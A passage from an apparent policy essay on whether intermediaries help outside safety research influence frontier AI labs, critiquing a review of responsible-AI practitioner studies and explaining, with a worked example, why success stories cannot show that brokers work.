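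Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and were adopting more toolkits and guidelines, but many still lacked training, support from their employers and tools that suited their daily work. These obstacles closely resemble what doctors said about clinical guidelines, and they are a reasonable guide to what an outside researcher may meet in a technology company. But interviews are poor evidence of whether an intermediary changed what a company did.

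The review also covers the whole AI industry, including work on subjects such as accessibility that has little to do with catastrophic risk. A bank that buys a model faces different decisions from a lab that trains one. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the literature provides very little evidence about Chinese developers. The search ended in August 2025, before METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report and the arrangements for embedded evaluators.

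Deng and colleagues excluded case studies that did not use empirical methods with human participants. This sensibly kept the review manageable, but it would rule out accounts based on company reports and evaluators' reviews, which are most of what outsiders have about frontier labs. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term and ethnographic research, in which someone observes an organisation from within. A lab would have to allow this and let researchers publish what they saw.

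### Why success stories cannot show that brokers work

Cases where outside work reached a lab can show how a finding got there, but they cannot show that the person who brought it caused the lab to act.

Suppose outside groups bring a lab 100 findings in a year, and a broker promotes 80 of them. The lab acts on 16 of those 80 and on four of the other 20. Anyone who studies only the 20 findings the lab acted on will see that 16 had a broker and may conclude that a broker is very useful. But the lab acted on a fifth of the findings in both groups, so the broker made no difference. That comparison requires counting the 80 findings the lab ignored as well.

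Real cases are harder to interpret than this example. A broker may promote findings that a lab already likes, which would inflate its success rate. The rate can also look too low if outside groups use a broker only for their most difficult requests. Successes with an intermediary also leave more evidence than those without one. METR publishes its reviews, whereas an engineer who improves a safety test after reading a paper may never tell anyone where the idea came from.

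The four cases above have this problem. All of them are well known partly because a lab or an evaluator wanted to publicise the work, and no list exists of similar proposals that disappeared. The groups involved also had unusually good access to the labs, so a university researcher with an equally useful result should not expect the same reception.

METR's reviews come closest to avoiding the problem, because they record what METR asked for before anyone knew what Anthropic would do, and they include failures as well as successes. Researchers could extend this method by compiling every recommendation that outside groups made to several labs in one year, noting which had an intermediary, and checking each one a year later. They would still need to compare recommendations of similar quality and difficulty, since labs will adopt easy advice more readily whoever brings it.

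A detailed record of one case, such as METR's question about training pressure, can sometimes establish more than a count of cases. But one case cannot show how often outsiders make a difference, or whether a dedicated broker would do better than an evaluator who asks good questions.
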